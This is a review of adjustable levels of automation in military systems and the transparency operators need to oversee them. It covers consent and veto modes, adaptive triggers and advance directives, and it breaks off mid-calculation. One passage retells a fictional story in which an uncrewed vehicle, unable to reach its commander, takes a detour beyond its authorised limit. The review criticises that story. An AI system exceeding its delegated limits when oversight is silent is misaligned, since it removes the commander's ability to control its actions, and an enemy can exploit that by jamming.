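# Adjustable Levels of Automation Under Commander Control, and the Role of Transparency in Military Judgement

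## Levels of automation, supervisory control and situation awareness

Many military systems do part of their work automatically, and some let people choose how much. An air defence battery can wait for a soldier to approve each launch, or it can launch unless the soldier objects. A ship's combat system can just sort radar contacts, or it can also propose which of them to shoot at. The level of automation is how a task is divided between person and machine, from fully manual to fully automatic. Since the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have argued over whether that level should change during an operation, who should change it, and how much of the machine's workings people need to see to set the level well.

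Autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out a task, including the choices within it, without human input. A missile system may be able to fight a whole engagement alone and still run at a low level of automation because its commander has ordered the crew to approve every shot.

### The ten-level scale

People outside the field tend to picture control as either manual or automatic. The best-known correction comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles when they set out a scale of ten levels, on which the computer does more at each step. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, give a later version, which runs roughly as follows:

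1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation once the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
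10. It acts alone and takes no account of the person.

The steps measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, and levels 5 and 6 concern who initiates the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the computer reports. At the top of the scale, then, more automation comes with less information for the user, the opposite of what advocates of transparency ask for.

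If a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, the aircraft will be overhead in four minutes. De Greef and Arciszewski describe the command team's work in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*. The team first combines sensor readings over time into a single "track" (correlation). It then determines what type of craft the track represents (classification) and whether that craft is friendly, neutral or hostile (identification). The clues include height, speed, manoeuvres, military formation and whether the aircraft keeps to an air lane. Next, the team separately judges how dangerous the aircraft is, since a hostile aircraft may pose no direct threat. The last step is engagement, which covers deciding to use some degree of force and carrying out that decision.

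| Setting | What the machine does | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | Displays the radar returns | Identifies the aircraft, judges the threat, picks a weapon and fires | No shot |
| Advisory (levels 2 to 4) | Computes a likely identity and offers one or more responses | Weighs the advice, decides and fires | No shot |
| Consent mode (level 5) | Selects a response, readies a missile and displays a request for approval | Approves or refuses | No shot |
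| Veto mode (level 6) | Selects a response, readies a missile and starts a countdown | Can stop the launch until the countdown ends | The missile leaves |
| Automatic (levels 7 to 10) | Identifies, selects and fires | Watches, or learns of the shot afterwards | The missile leaves |

The largest change in the table is between consent mode, in which the system acts only after a person approves, and veto mode, in which it acts unless a person stops it in time. The system's calculations can be identical in both, but the effect of doing nothing differs. A distracted officer may fail to stop a real attacker in consent mode, or let the ship shoot down an airliner in veto mode. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the two modes "management by consent" and "management by exception", and illustrate them with the two operating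 modes of the American Patriot missile system. A veto is also useful only if the countdown leaves enough time to use it. If the ship's officer has 20 seconds, the aircraft covers five kilometres while the officer notices the warning, works out whether it is right and reaches for the control.

Authors do not agree on these labels. In the naval scheme of de Greef and Arciszewski, "consent" names a setting in which the machine compares its assessment of each track with the officer's and flags any difference, but takes no action.

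### Four stages, each with its own level

The table assigns one level of automation to a whole task, but real systems seldom automate every part of a task equally. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting any task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. On the ship, the radar might search and build tracks with no human help, and software might compute a probable identity for every track but only recommend a response, with the missile launching only when the officer turns a key. No single number on the ten-level scale describes that ship, because its analysis is highly automated and its action is manual.

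At least one fielded weapon distributes automation in a similar way. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, as having fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, so that a person controls execution.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who proposed the four-stage model, thought that information gathering and analysis could be highly automated with few drawbacks, provided the algorithms were reliable. For risky decisions involving lethality or safety, they recommended a moderate level of automation, with a person taking part in the steps that lead to the decision and making the final choice. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, an aid that organises information leaves the raw data in view, and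 the user still has to judge the value of each option. An aid that ranks the options makes that judgement for the user, who may then stop looking for alternatives that are not on the list.

By that standard THAAD's profile is debatable, since it heavily automates decision selection and relies on human control of the action. A person who turns a key after reading "hostile, engage" formally controls the shot. Whether that person has exercised military judgement (weighing aims, risks, law and uncertain information when deciding on the use of force) depends on what happened in the earlier stages.

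Choosing a level of automation for each stage means weighing the automation's reliability, the consequences of failure, and its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. Hawley and colleagues report that the model's developers argued for keeping people active in control even where a fully automated design would in theory perform better. Four stages may also be too coarse. Cummings and colleagues cite a proposal to divide each stage into subtasks with their own levels. On the ship, "decision" would be divided into planning, replanning and the quick allocation of weapons.

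### Supervisory control

An officer who no longer plots tracks by hand does what researchers call supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening. According to Hawley and colleagues, the idea came from Sheridan's interest in spaceflight. Signals between the ground and a distant craft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer in real time. Sheridan suggested dividing the "control intelligence" between the controllers and the machines on board. A similar division helps on a warship, where the obstacle to manual control is the speed and number of the targets.

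Sheridan listed five functions that stay with the human supervisor. On the ship they look like this:

- **Planning.** Before the watch begins, someone decides what the ship must protect and how much risk to civil air traffic is tolerable.
- **Instructing** (Sheridan's word is "teaching"). Someone enters those choices into the system as air lanes, identification criteria and the range by which every track must have an identity.
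- **Monitoring.** The officer divides attention among the displays and checks that the system is behaving as expected.
- **Intervening.** A radio call establishes that the unknown aircraft is an airliner with a faulty transponder, and the officer overrides the machine's label or takes over the engagement.
- **Learning.** Afterwards the crew works out that flights from a nearby airport often look suspicious to the software, and can predict the next false alarm.

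The functions form nested loops. Monitoring repeats continuously. Intervening leads back to instructing, because a person who steps in usually has to give the machine a new goal. Learning leads back to planning before the next operation.

Different people may perform these functions, which gives rise to the distinction between commander and operator. A commander decides the aim, the limits on force, the ranges and criteria, and which tasks may run in which mode. An operator works within those decisions, mostly by monitoring and intervening. On a small crew, one person may fill both roles. Hawley and colleagues suggest that air defence crews should learn the functions in stages over a career, starting with monitoring and intervening and ending with planning. This order roughly matches the progression from operator to commander.

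Operators and commanders have different reasons for overriding a machine. An operator steps in because the machine has made an error. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add another reason, which is that the commander's goals have changed. For example, if headquarters reports that an evacuation flight will cross the area, the ship's software may be working correctly but applying criteria that are now dangerous.

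### Situation awareness, automation bias and transparency

Monitoring works only if the person doing it knows what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An officer who sees a track's height and speed has reached the first level. Realising that it has left the air lane and turned towards the ship is the second, and expecting it to come within attack range in 90 seconds is the third. Situation awareness is hard to measure. In a common laboratory method, researchers question people during the task, but Cummings and colleagues note doubts about whether the questions disturb the work, and a dispute over how closely awareness tracks performance.

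Automation can reduce situation awareness. In what is known as the out-of-the-loop problem, a person who only monitors a system is slower to detect abnormalities and to take over, and loses manual skill through lack of practice. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automated systems may depend on the skills of people who once did the work by hand, which the next generation of operators will never have acquired. Too little automation also causes problems. Cummings and colleagues list overload under time pressure, biased human shortcuts and inconsistent performance, so lowering the level of automation is not necessarily safer.

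Automation bias is a different failing, because it can affect an operator who is awake and busy. It means accepting a system's output without adequate checking, or failing to check for things the system has not flagged. The ship's officer might accept the label "hostile" although the speed on the same screen fits an airliner, or might miss a second aircraft, low and close to the coast, because the software raised no alert. Consent mode does not prevent this, because an officer who approves every recommendation produces the same result as automatic fire, only more slowly.

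Transparency is the extent to which a system lets its user see what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, with what uncertainty. A ship's display might read only "HOSTILE", or it might read "probably hostile, 70 per cent; outside the air lane and descending; no confirmed aircraft type; in attack range in 90 seconds". The second display gives the officer something to check against other evidence, starting with the missing aircraft type. Showing more data does not by itself make a system transparent, since a raw radar picture shows all the data without explaining it.

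Greater transparency can increase an operator's workload. Cummings and colleagues describe early trials in which military personnel matched missiles to missions on two displays. One listed the details with only light filtering, and the other presented the problem graphically, with an algorithm that narrowed the choices. Users generally found that the detailed display made too much work and that the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. This trade-off is harder to manage when the operator has only 20 seconds to veto a decision, because every line of explanation takes time to read.

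### Who may change the level

With static automation, the designer fixes the level in advance. If the ship's designers chose consent mode for firing, the officer approves each shot whether one aircraft is approaching or twelve. With adaptable automation, the user changes the level. An officer expecting a raid might automate identification but keep firing in consent mode. With adaptive automation, the system changes its own level. The trigger may be an event, such as a track remaining unidentified past the range by which it should have been identified, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological sign of strain, a model of the operator's workload, or a combination of these. Researchers use "adaptable" and "adaptive" loosely. Hawley and colleagues, for instance, write "adaptive" where the operator makes the choice.

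Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off between letting the system change its own level of automation and leaving the change to the user. A system that changes its own level may do so unexpectedly, which can damage the awareness it was meant to protect, and experienced operators may resent a computer controlling when they get help. Leaving the change to the user makes the system more predictable but adds another task, which De Greef and Arciszewski argue that operators who are already overloaded would very likely neglect as well. Weapons add a reason to leave the change to the user, because software that moved the ship from consent mode to veto mode by itself would change what the officer has to do to prevent a death, possibly when the officer is least likely to notice.

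Intermediate arrangements let the operator consent to or veto a change in the level of automation, as well as a shot. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early adaptive systems either request permission before raising the level or warn that they will raise it unless the operator objects. They make an exception for certain responses that protect the crew, which would not need permission. They also want software that lets the operator set, before a mission, the conditions under which automation will take over, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter pilots, already did.

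That last arrangement is partly adaptable and partly adaptive. Suppose a ship's commander decides in the morning that firing will switch to veto mode whenever more than six hostile tracks approach at once, and a seventh appears that afternoon. The commander made the choice and can answer for it, but the machine has still changed its own behaviour, and the operator needs to know immediately.

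## Designs that let a commander change the level during an operation

Engineers have worked for decades on how to change the division of work between people and machine while an operation is running. One solution is a rule such as "switch to veto mode when a seventh hostile track appears". The solutions differ in who makes the change, when they make it, and what the machine does if nobody answers it. The last of these matters a good deal in battle, where people are often too busy to answer. British, American and Dutch groups developed the older designs, mostly between the late 1990s and 2010. Three proposals published since 2023 go further, but so far they exist only on paper or in a computer model.

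### Six levels for a fast-jet pilot

The British scheme was developed in the Cognitive Cockpit, a Ministry of Defence research project on helping the pilots of fast jets. Robert Taylor and his colleagues called it PACT, for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. It reduces the ten-level scale to six, with most levels named after military terms for the support one unit gives another.

| PACT level | What the computer does | If the pilot does nothing |
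|---|---|---|
| 0. Under command | Nothing on its own account | Nothing happens |
| 1. At call | Advises when the pilot asks | Nothing happens |
| 2. Advisory | Offers advice unasked | Nothing happens |
| 3. In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Nothing happens |
| 4. Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | The action goes ahead |
| 5. Automatic | Acts; the pilot can only interrupt | The action goes ahead |

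The pilot sets a level for each task rather than for the whole aircraft. A pilot might keep weapon release under command, put route planning in support, and leave flares and chaff on automatic because an incoming missile allows only seconds to respond.

These settings can come from the pilot's standing preferences or from pre-flight planning. In the air, the pilot can change them by voice or touch panel. The computer can also change them, but only under rules the pilot agreed to beforehand. Taylor's group thought of the arrangement as a contract in which the computer has only the authority the pilot has granted for that task.

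A silent fast-jet pilot may be busy, but may also be disoriented or unconscious, which is seldom a concern in a ship's operations room. The project therefore also worked on monitoring the pilot's behaviour and physiology, and its researchers considered a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. PACT got as far as a cockpit simulator.

### Calling a play

PACT's levels are easy to learn, but they convey little. A pilot who puts route planning "in support" has told the computer when it needs approval and nothing about what sort of route to plan. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman started instead from the way a supervisor briefs a capable subordinate. Their "delegation interface" is best known in the form called Playbook, after the book of set moves that a sports team rehearses and a coach calls by name. It works roughly like this:

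1. Before the operation, designers and users build a library of plays. Each play is a template that breaks a job into smaller tasks and lists acceptable ways of doing them.
2. During the operation, the user calls a play by name.
3. The user constrains it as tightly as seems worthwhile. That may mean giving only the goal, or ruling out a method, or specifying the vehicle, the route and the timing.
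4. The software fills in whatever the user left open and checks that the resulting plan is feasible.
5. The user starts the play, watches it run, and can revise part of it or call another.

In this design, the user sets the level of automation by how much of the plan they leave blank, rather than by choosing it from a menu. The level can differ from one part of the plan to the next.

*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) adapted the idea for a soldier in charge of several robots. In its test case, one operator had to make a road safe for a convoy, using two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter. The operator chooses a template such as reconnaissance, surveillance, or finding and destroying roadside bombs. The operator alone can set some parameters, and either the operator or the software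 can set the rest. Once the mission starts, the planning panel becomes a monitoring panel, where the operator can keep the overview or look into a single robot's fault. An on-screen assistant suggests next steps and flags critical problems, and the operator can switch it off. Freedy and colleagues had designed the interface but had not yet run experiments with it. A simpler game of capture the flag with robots had already given the general concept partial support.

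The Dutch research organisation TNO later applied plays to naval operations. *IMMENS*, a 2022 paper by Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, describes a planning system for frigates with small crews. The command team sets the aim, and the software scores the current situation against it and proposes plays. For instance, if injuries lower the crew safety score, the software may propose a medical evacuation by helicopter. A crew member can click on the play to see the suggested settings, then accept or change them. People make the final decision on which plans start. Naval experts who tried TNO's interactive demonstrator in a scenario of escorting a valuable ship found plays clear and useful. The paper leaves open the harder question of whether anyone can write down a ship's goals completely enough for software to plan from them.

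In a playbook, nothing happens until the user calls a play, but the play then continues without further input. A user who calls a play and turns to another screen has therefore, in effect, moved from consent to supervision.

### Workload, unpredictability and competence

Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off among workload, unpredictability and competence to explain why it is not always best to give a loose order and leave the details to the machine. Workload is the attention and effort the user spends directing the automation. Unpredictability is the extent to which the user cannot say what the automation will do. Competence is the automation's capacity to do the right thing across the situations it may meet. At a given level of competence, they argued, workload falls only if unpredictability rises, because the machine has to settle every detail that the user does not.

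An officer guarding a convoy can say "protect the convoy" in two seconds, but will not know which aircraft the ship will warn, follow or shoot at. Specifying a response for each of 20 tracks removes that doubt but may take longer than the attack. A crude rule, such as firing at anything closing faster than 300 metres a second, keeps workload low and makes the ship's behaviour perfectly predictable. But it also makes the system less competent, because the ship will shoot down a friendly fighter returning above that speed.

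Better engineering helps, but a more competent machine does more things in more situations, so the user has more behaviour to predict. Training may help as much. Barnhoorn and colleagues expect crews to rehearse their plays before an operation, so that everyone aboard knows what to expect when someone calls one. Crews still have to work to understand each play, but they can do so before any fighting starts.

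Miller and Parasuraman wanted the user to choose the right balance with each order, because they did not think a designer could find it once and for all. Freedy and colleagues warn that a delegation interface may add to the user's workload or distribute it badly, and that switching between tasks may take too long.

### Levels by task and by track

In the naval design that de Greef and Arciszewski developed at TNO, the officer and the software assess each track at the same time, and the system stores the two assessments separately. The four levels of automation differ in how the software's assessment is used. At ADVICE, the officer can look it up with a key press. At CONSENT, the software only flags where its assessment differs from the officer's. At VETO, the software acts on its own assessment and alerts the officer, who can intervene. At SYSTEM, the software takes over the task entirely.

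Each level of automation applies to one task on one track. De Greef and Arciszewski found that dividing work by task alone was awkward, because a task like identification repeats for each track, and an officer may want help with some tracks but not others.

Suppose a warfare officer has 24 tracks on the screen at two in the afternoon. Fourteen are airliners, seven have no firm identity, and three are hostile aircraft patrolling at a distance. The officer has set three levels:

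| Class of track | Task and level | What the software does | If the officer does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Identification at SYSTEM | Keeps each identity up to date | The software's identity stands |
| Unidentified contacts | Identification at CONSENT | Flags any difference from the officer's view | The officer's identity stands and the alert stays open |
| Hostile aircraft | Engagement at ADVICE | Holds a recommended response ready to view | No shot |

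At twenty past two, ten fast boats leave the coast together, and the unidentified class grows from 7 to 17. The officer moves identification for that class from CONSENT to VETO and leaves the other two settings unchanged. From then on, the software's label for each boat takes effect immediately, with an alert, and the officer reverses any label that looks wrong.

How much this helps depends on why the boats are unidentified. The TNO researchers distinguish "pending" tracks, which the operator has not had time to look at, from "unknown" tracks, which there is too little information to identify. Software can clear a backlog of pending tracks. For unknown tracks, it usually has no better evidence than the officer, yet at VETO its guess is used as the label.

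The change may also have effects the officer did not intend. If the officer's settings apply to whole classes, a boat that the software labels hostile also takes on the engagement setting for the hostile class. Here that is harmless, because engagement is at ADVICE and a shot still needs the officer. If engagement had been at VETO, a single mistaken label could have led to a launch without any further human act. An officer who changes one level therefore needs to know how the software will act on the result under the other levels.

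TNO's software can make some switches itself. In what de Greef and Arciszewski call global aiding, it takes over tracks when the officer appears overloaded and hands them back when the workload falls. It monitors for a growing number of disagreements between the two assessments and for slower responses to alerts. It also estimates workload from the number of tracks and the share of difficult ones, using a model in which people should be busy for no more than 70 to 80 per cent of the time. It is meant to take over the work that contributes least to the officer's situation awareness first.

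Local aiding is a safety net for individual cases, because an officer who is coping well overall may still miss one aircraft or keep putting off a decision about it. Most triggers are based on distance: a track is still unidentified at the range by which it should have an identity, nobody has engaged an incoming missile, or a target is about to come too close for a weapon to work.

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) adds "working agreements" to stop the software from taking over more than its users want to give it. The user sets a lower and an upper bound on automation in advance, and the software adapts only between them. If the upper bound for engaging aircraft is ADVICE, an overloaded officer gets help with identification, but the software never takes over the firing. Whoever writes the agreement also has to decide whether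 the safety net may cross these bounds, because the two conflict when nobody has engaged a missile.

TNO built this design, and eight naval officers tried it in a realistic simulated command centre. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency effect of 60 per cent.

### When there is no time to choose

The officer in the example changed a level when 34 tracks were on the screen and the boats were just leaving the coast. Five minutes later, the officer might not have managed it. The main objection to adaptable automation is that choosing a level is itself a task, and users most need to do it when they have the least time.

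A supervisor or colleague who sees that the officer is struggling could choose the level of automation instead. De Greef and Arciszewski thought this more feasible than leaving the choice to the struggling officer, although they expected the supervisor to also need independent measurements of workload. A ship with a shrinking crew may have no one to fill this role.

If the machine decides when to change the level, it must detect overload, which has proved difficult. Physiological signals lag behind events and can show strain in someone who is working harder but still performing well. Response times also have problems. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (2007), de Greef and Arciszewski tested a trigger on recordings from an earlier trial with naval warfare officers. One officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge an alert, with a standard error of three seconds,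 so any response slower than 35.9 seconds would have prompted the system to take more authority. In one scenario, seven of the officer's 21 responses were slower than the model's normal band.

The standard error seems to be the wrong measure. It describes how precisely the average is known, not how much single responses vary, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Ordinary slow responses will therefore set off the trigger, and more often the longer the system collects data on the officer. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded for different reasons that response times needed supplementing, so the later design also counts tracks.

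The better reply to the objection is to set the terms for the level of automation in advance, as PACT does with pre-agreed rules and TNO does with working agreements. The commander can then decide on the level when there is time to think, and the operator follows that decision instead of having to make one. However, the commander has to foresee which situations will arise, and the operator has to remember what the commander decided about them.

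*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a TNO design for uncrewed naval boats that gives the boats a lot of freedom in collecting and interpreting sensor data and less in choosing and carrying out responses. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, run automatically. Escalatory or safety-critical actions run in a "human-approved" mode. The crew configures the modes before the mission and can "hard-lock" a critical task to human approval, so that nobody can switch it to automatic once the boats are at sea.

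In the human-approved mode, as van Tuijn and colleagues define it, a boat acts either when a person approves or when a visible countdown runs out, so it is effectively veto mode with an approval button. A commander who hard-locks a weapon to this mode, believing that nothing will happen without a "yes", has allowed it to act unless someone objects in time. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn of mode confusion, meaning that operators may misunderstand who is in control, and the label "human-approved" seems likely to cause some. The design is still a concept, and the evaluation was small. Two naval experts compared the single-level interfaces, and two more looked at the mixed one.

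### Directives signed before the operation

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes the idea of advance terms much further. Some systems, such as software that counters a cyberattack, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as a surveillance vessel crossing an ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that nobody could stay attentive. Devitt argues that a person watching either kind of system in real time adds little, and that the careful thinking has to happen beforehand.

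Devitt's "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander works through possible scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and operational experts. Fast operations are slowed down and slow ones speeded up until a person can follow each decision. The commander then signs a directive that describes the system, the conditions it needs, and its permitted missions and limits. It also covers the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and what records to keep.

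Once out of contact, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for them. It reports when communications resume. The design assumes that nobody will be available to answer, so it needs no special rule for when the commander does not respond. The drawback is that the commander cannot change the level while contact is lost. The directive can contain branches, but only for situations that someone anticipated.

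Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is weak. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. War is similarly unpredictable. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to a few functions that planners understand well. This is plausible for a robot searching a collapsed mine, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but less plausible for a weapon used among civilians. The directive is only a proposal, and Devitt leaves its specific legal and ethical limits to be worked out for each use.

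### Authority computed from trust

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, take the opposite route and let the level vary continuously. Their "dynamic autonomy calibration" treats the machine's authority as a quantity that rises with the user's trust and with the awareness that user and machine share, and falls with uncertainty about the environment. With the weights they chose for their example, the rule is:

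rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

People influence the rule mainly through its weights, which express an oversight policy set in advance. Nobody switches modes during the operation. In the model, an authority value of 0.2 helps determine how much work stays with the human. It does not correspond to consent or veto mode, and it does not specify what the machine may do when a request goes unanswered.

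Maathuis and Cools ran the model on an imaginary cyberattack against air defences in a coastal city, where the same attack might cut off hospital data. Trust began at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The awareness and uncertainty terms cancel out, at 0.0875 each, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18 despite low trust and poor awareness. Under their policy, authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But if uncertainty runs from zero to one like the other quantities, even maximum uncertainty leaves the rate slightly positive, at 0.0175. On these numbers, trust or awareness must also drop before this rule reduces authority. The model also cuts authority when the user's mental load passes a threshold.

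In the simulation, trust collapsed after about half an hour, and authority fell abruptly with it. The model's score for proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, was positive for only 44 per cent of the one-hour window, so the attack failed the model's legal test. Maathuis and Cools count the run as evidence that the model works. The run shows that the equations can withdraw authority, but no officer took part, and nobody has tested whether people could follow an authority level that changes from minute to minute.

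### From supervision to oversight

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase with a different meaning. They want commanders to treat capable machines much as they treat subordinates under mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to them. The commander would exercise oversight by certifying the machine beforehand, setting its limits and receiving reports, instead of supervising it by watching it, ready to override. They argue for this partly on grounds of speed and partly because an enemy can jam the radio links of any system that depends on constant human control.

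A fictional story illustrates this. A soldier lies badly wounded, no helicopter can get in, and the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle instead. The vehicle offers three routes, which trade speed against concealment. The commander picks the middle one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if it becomes too exposed, and to send a recommendation if any detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle conspicuous, it slows down, adding 2 or 3 per cent. This is within its limit, so it acts without approval and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message to the commander, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

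Hepworth and colleagues see the episode as an example of the disciplined initiative a good subordinate would show. They use the story to revise an earlier, more doubtful assessment by the analyst Robert Bunker of whether machines can work from a commander's intent. The story cannot support that revision, because they decided that the vehicle would judge correctly and have neither built nor tested it.

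In the story, "oversight" would let the vehicle act with more autonomy when nobody answers. The commander had asked for a recommendation but had not said what to do if no reply came, and the vehicle treated the silence as grounds for relaxing its limits. Under that rule, an enemy who jams the radio also raises the level of automation, when the commander cannot lower it again. Stopping is not a safe default either, because the soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited at the tree. The commander could have added one sentence to the order before the vehicle left, saying what to do if contact was lost and which limits would still hold.

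## Why greater autonomy is said to require greater transparency

Officers who give a machine more freedom, whether through a play, a signed directive or a spoken order, usually still count on someone to notice when it goes wrong. Research on automation suggests that people become less dependable at this as the machine gets better. Many engineers and psychologists therefore conclude that the more a system does by itself, the more it has to show the people responsible for it. Much of that argument is sound, but it is missing a step, and a simple cost calculation can turn it into a case for removing the human check altogether.

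### The automation conundrum

As automation takes on more work and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they need to. Endsley (2017) called this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy*. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) lists several ways automation can increase: extra functions, longer periods of automatic running, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks.

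Suppose two ships run different identification software. One program mislabels one track in 20, so its crew sees errors on every watch and learns what they look like. The other mislabels one in 1,000, so its crew may go weeks without seeing a mistake and has little reason to check the next label and little practice at checking.

Endsley cites a review of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing. The accidents show that the problem is real, but they cannot establish that it grows as automation becomes more reliable, because the review leaves out all the flights on which automation prevented an accident. Laboratory comparisons of different levels of automation test that claim more directly.

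Better automation can reduce the number of mistakes a ship makes even if, as the conundrum suggests, the crew becomes worse at checking. If 50 labels in 1,000 are wrong and the crew catches 60 per cent of them, 20 errors get through. If 10 are wrong and the crew catches only 20 per cent, eight get through. The kind of failure may change, however. Christopher Wickens describes a "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but makes the outcome more catastrophic when something unusual happens.

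### How a monitor falls out of the loop

The U.S. Air Force report *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published while Endsley was the service's chief scientist, traces the out-of-the-loop problem to several causes besides fading vigilance, including displays that give little feedback on what the automation is doing.

A subtler cause is the shift from active to passive processing. An officer who identifies an aircraft by hand has to find its height, compare its speed with an airliner's and reach a conclusion. If software does this instead, the officer may see the same numbers but does not have to use them, and so takes less in.

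Users also need a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. Even highly trained pilots do not always understand every mode of their flight-guidance systems. According to Endsley, machine learning makes a mental model harder to form because the system has no readable rules and its behaviour can change as it learns. Its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on.

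People who knew their awareness was poor could compensate by slowing down and gathering more information, but often they don't know. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's actual awareness and their own estimates of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency and 21 per cent reported relying on it too much. These reports could all be true, because a driver with spare attention may see more at some moments and much less at others.

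Transparency addresses only part of the out-of-the-loop problem. A better display can supply missing feedback and help users build an accurate mental model. It does much less for an officer whose attention has drifted, and reading a machine's reasons is still more passive than working out the answer. The problem is therefore at least as good an argument for leaving people some of the work as for transparency, and the Air Force report favours intermediate levels of automation partly for that reason.

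### What the system should show

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue for transparency without relying on the claim that people who monitor machines get bored. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Self-sufficiency corresponds to autonomy as a capacity, and self-directedness corresponds roughly to the level of automation that people allow.

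People tend to over-trust a machine that has more freedom than it can handle. Too little freedom wastes a machine's abilities, as with the early Mars rovers, which NASA micromanaged with a large team of engineers because failure would have cost so much. But even when a capable machine has a suitable amount of freedom, the people around it cannot coordinate their work with it, however alert they are, unless they can tell what it is doing and what it will do next.

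Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed a model of what such people need to see. The SAT model, as they call it, borrows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and applies them to the machine. Suppose a ground robot accompanying an infantry squad changes its route:

| SAT level | What the user learns | What the robot's display might show |
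|---|---|---|
| 1. What | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Going to the next observation point; switching to the eastern track |
| 2. Why | Reasoning and constraints | Western track exposed to fire; no recent information on the eastern bridge |
| 3. What next | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrival in 14 to 20 minutes if the bridge is intact |

In Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and a user in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. A squad leader under fire can use the proposed action and the likely arrival time to decide whether to accept the new route, and leave the reasons for later.

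The model aims for calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. A display that shows that a robot is unreliable should therefore make the squad trust the robot less.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. A rise in confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 looks trivial, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also advise describing military outcomes by the chance of success, because people take bigger risks when the same facts are presented as losses. That may help an officer stay calm, but it also means that a designer can influence a decision to use force just by choosing the wording.

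### When a human check is worth having

Chen and colleagues sort the results of human review with signal detection theory, a method of scoring how well people tell a signal from noise. A user can accept a right recommendation, accept a wrong one, refuse a right one or refuse a wrong one. (Their list also has a fifth outcome, in which the user overrides a wrong recommendation and substitutes another wrong answer.) A simple calculation, purely as an illustration, puts a price on the four main outcomes. Let

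- e be the share of recommendations that are wrong,
- d the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong one,
- f the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one,
- Cw the cost of acting on a wrong one, and
- Cm the cost of refusing a right one.

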